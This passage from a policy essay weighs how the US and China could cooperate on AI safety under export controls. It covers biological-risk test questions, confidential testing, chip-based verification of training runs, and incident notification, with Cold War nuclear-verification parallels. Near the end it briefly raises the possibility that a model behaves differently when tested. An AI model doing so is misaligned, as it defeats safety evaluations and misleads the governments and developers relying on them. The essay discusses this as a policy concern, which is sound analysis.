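Sharing test questions privately is hardly easier. Some of the material falls under export controls on technology for producing dangerous pathogens, and government agencies may have classified other parts. Companies also keep their questions secret so that models don't learn the answers during training. Even arguing about whether a question is well written can reveal its answer, so revising the test is as risky as handing it over.

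A narrower version could pass, in which the partners publish a list of the skills a test should cover, without questions or answers, and practise on harmless microbes. They could also try a testing system that keeps the questions private. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of such systems. In principle, a Chinese model could answer American questions inside a protected computer that shows both sides only the score. The Americans would have to trust that their questions didn't leak, and the Chinese that nobody copied their model, which is much the same problem that inspectors of nuclear warheads faced.

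The governments could exchange the material themselves. But many of the officials who know most about biological weapons work in defence, and American end-use rules are especially strict about giving technology to the Chinese military.

### How the four proposals compare

The table gives a verdict and a reason for each of the four steps. The reasons include any cases where part of a proposal would get a better verdict than the whole.

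| Proposal | Stating it | Revising it | Testing it jointly | Delivering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-notification format | **Passes.** A blank form contains no controlled technology. | **Passes.** The experts need only drafts and sample cases. | **Passes.** A drill can use invented incidents and needs no AI model. | **Passes.** The governments have a channel but no public rules for using it. |
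| Common testing procedure | **Passes if published.** Drafts meant for publication also fall outside US export rules. | **Needs company consent.** Academics can do part of the work, but engineers know how tests fail on unreleased models. | **Passes if published.** This covers models with published weights; others need company consent and perhaps a licence. | **Passes.** Bessent has said he expects to exchange such practices. |
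| Verifying training runs through chips | **Passes if published.** The general method reveals nothing about a particular chip. | **Needs a licence and company consent.** Engineers must discuss secret security hardware. | **Fails.** Small trials are possible, but neither side is likely to open a leading data centre. | **Passes if published.** Officials can read the design but have no agreed limit for it to check. |
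| Biological-risk test material | **Passes if published.** This applies only to a list of skills, without questions or answers. | **Needs a licence and company consent.** Discussing a question can reveal the answer. | **Fails.** Neither side can safely show the other its questions and answers. | **Needs a licence.** Governments would have to approve the transfer of the material itself. |

Chinese law could change some of these entries. A Chinese engineer needs to consider China's export and secrecy rules before revising anything, and officials have published little about how they apply those rules to AI safety.

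### Would anything important get through?

The proposals that pass most easily constrain AI developers least, so a sceptic could accept every entry in the table and still think the channels useless. A notification form doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system. A reliable check on large training runs might make it possible to limit them, but the joint test, which that proposal needs most, does not pass today's controls.

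If the engineers who work on the most advanced models stay away, the others may agree on a testing procedure that those models can pass while remaining dangerous. Both governments might then become less cautious because of a test that doesn't work, which could leave them worse off than if they had no common test.

Fear of penalties can also keep the engineers who do attend meetings from saying anything new. An American who misjudges what is controlled risks prison, and a Chinese engineer who does so may be unable to leave the country again. Neither gains much from helping a foreigner correct a draft, so both are safest repeating what their companies have already published. A sceptic could then ask why they need to meet, since anyone can read published papers at home.

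Scientists discussing published research can do more than read prepared statements. They can disagree about a method, discover that they mean different things by the same word, and find out which version the other government might accept. The black boxes of 1962 relied on open seismology. Soviet officials could have read about seismometers in a journal, but they took up the black box idea after Soviet scientists had worked on it with Americans.

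Companies that expect governments to adopt a test have a reason to publish their safety methods, because they would rather help write the test than follow one written by people who have never used their models. This incentive doesn't help with biological material, and it helps only partly with chips.

Official adoption would reduce some of the fear. An engineer who attends at her government's request, with written instructions on what she may discuss, runs much less risk than one who has to judge for herself. Through the intergovernmental dialogue, the two governments could provide such instructions and turn a private trial into an official one, as the American and Soviet governments did when they measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. That depends on whether they bring technical staff into the dialogue, and so far they have not said that they will.

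The sceptic's argument about false reassurance is harder to answer, because tests on published models can't settle it. The partners could reduce the danger by treating a common procedure as a minimum and requiring developers to report any sign that a model has behaved differently when tested. They would still rely on the developers to notice such signs and report them honestly.

Licences could in theory allow exchanges that can't happen through publication. No law prevents Washington from approving a joint test with a Chinese company, but the politics are less encouraging. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, a *China Daily* editorial accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China, and in the week of the meeting the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. An official who licensed a joint test would be making an exception to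 a policy his own department had just made stricter. The American seismologists of 1986 got their export licence quickly, but only for ordinary earthquake equipment.
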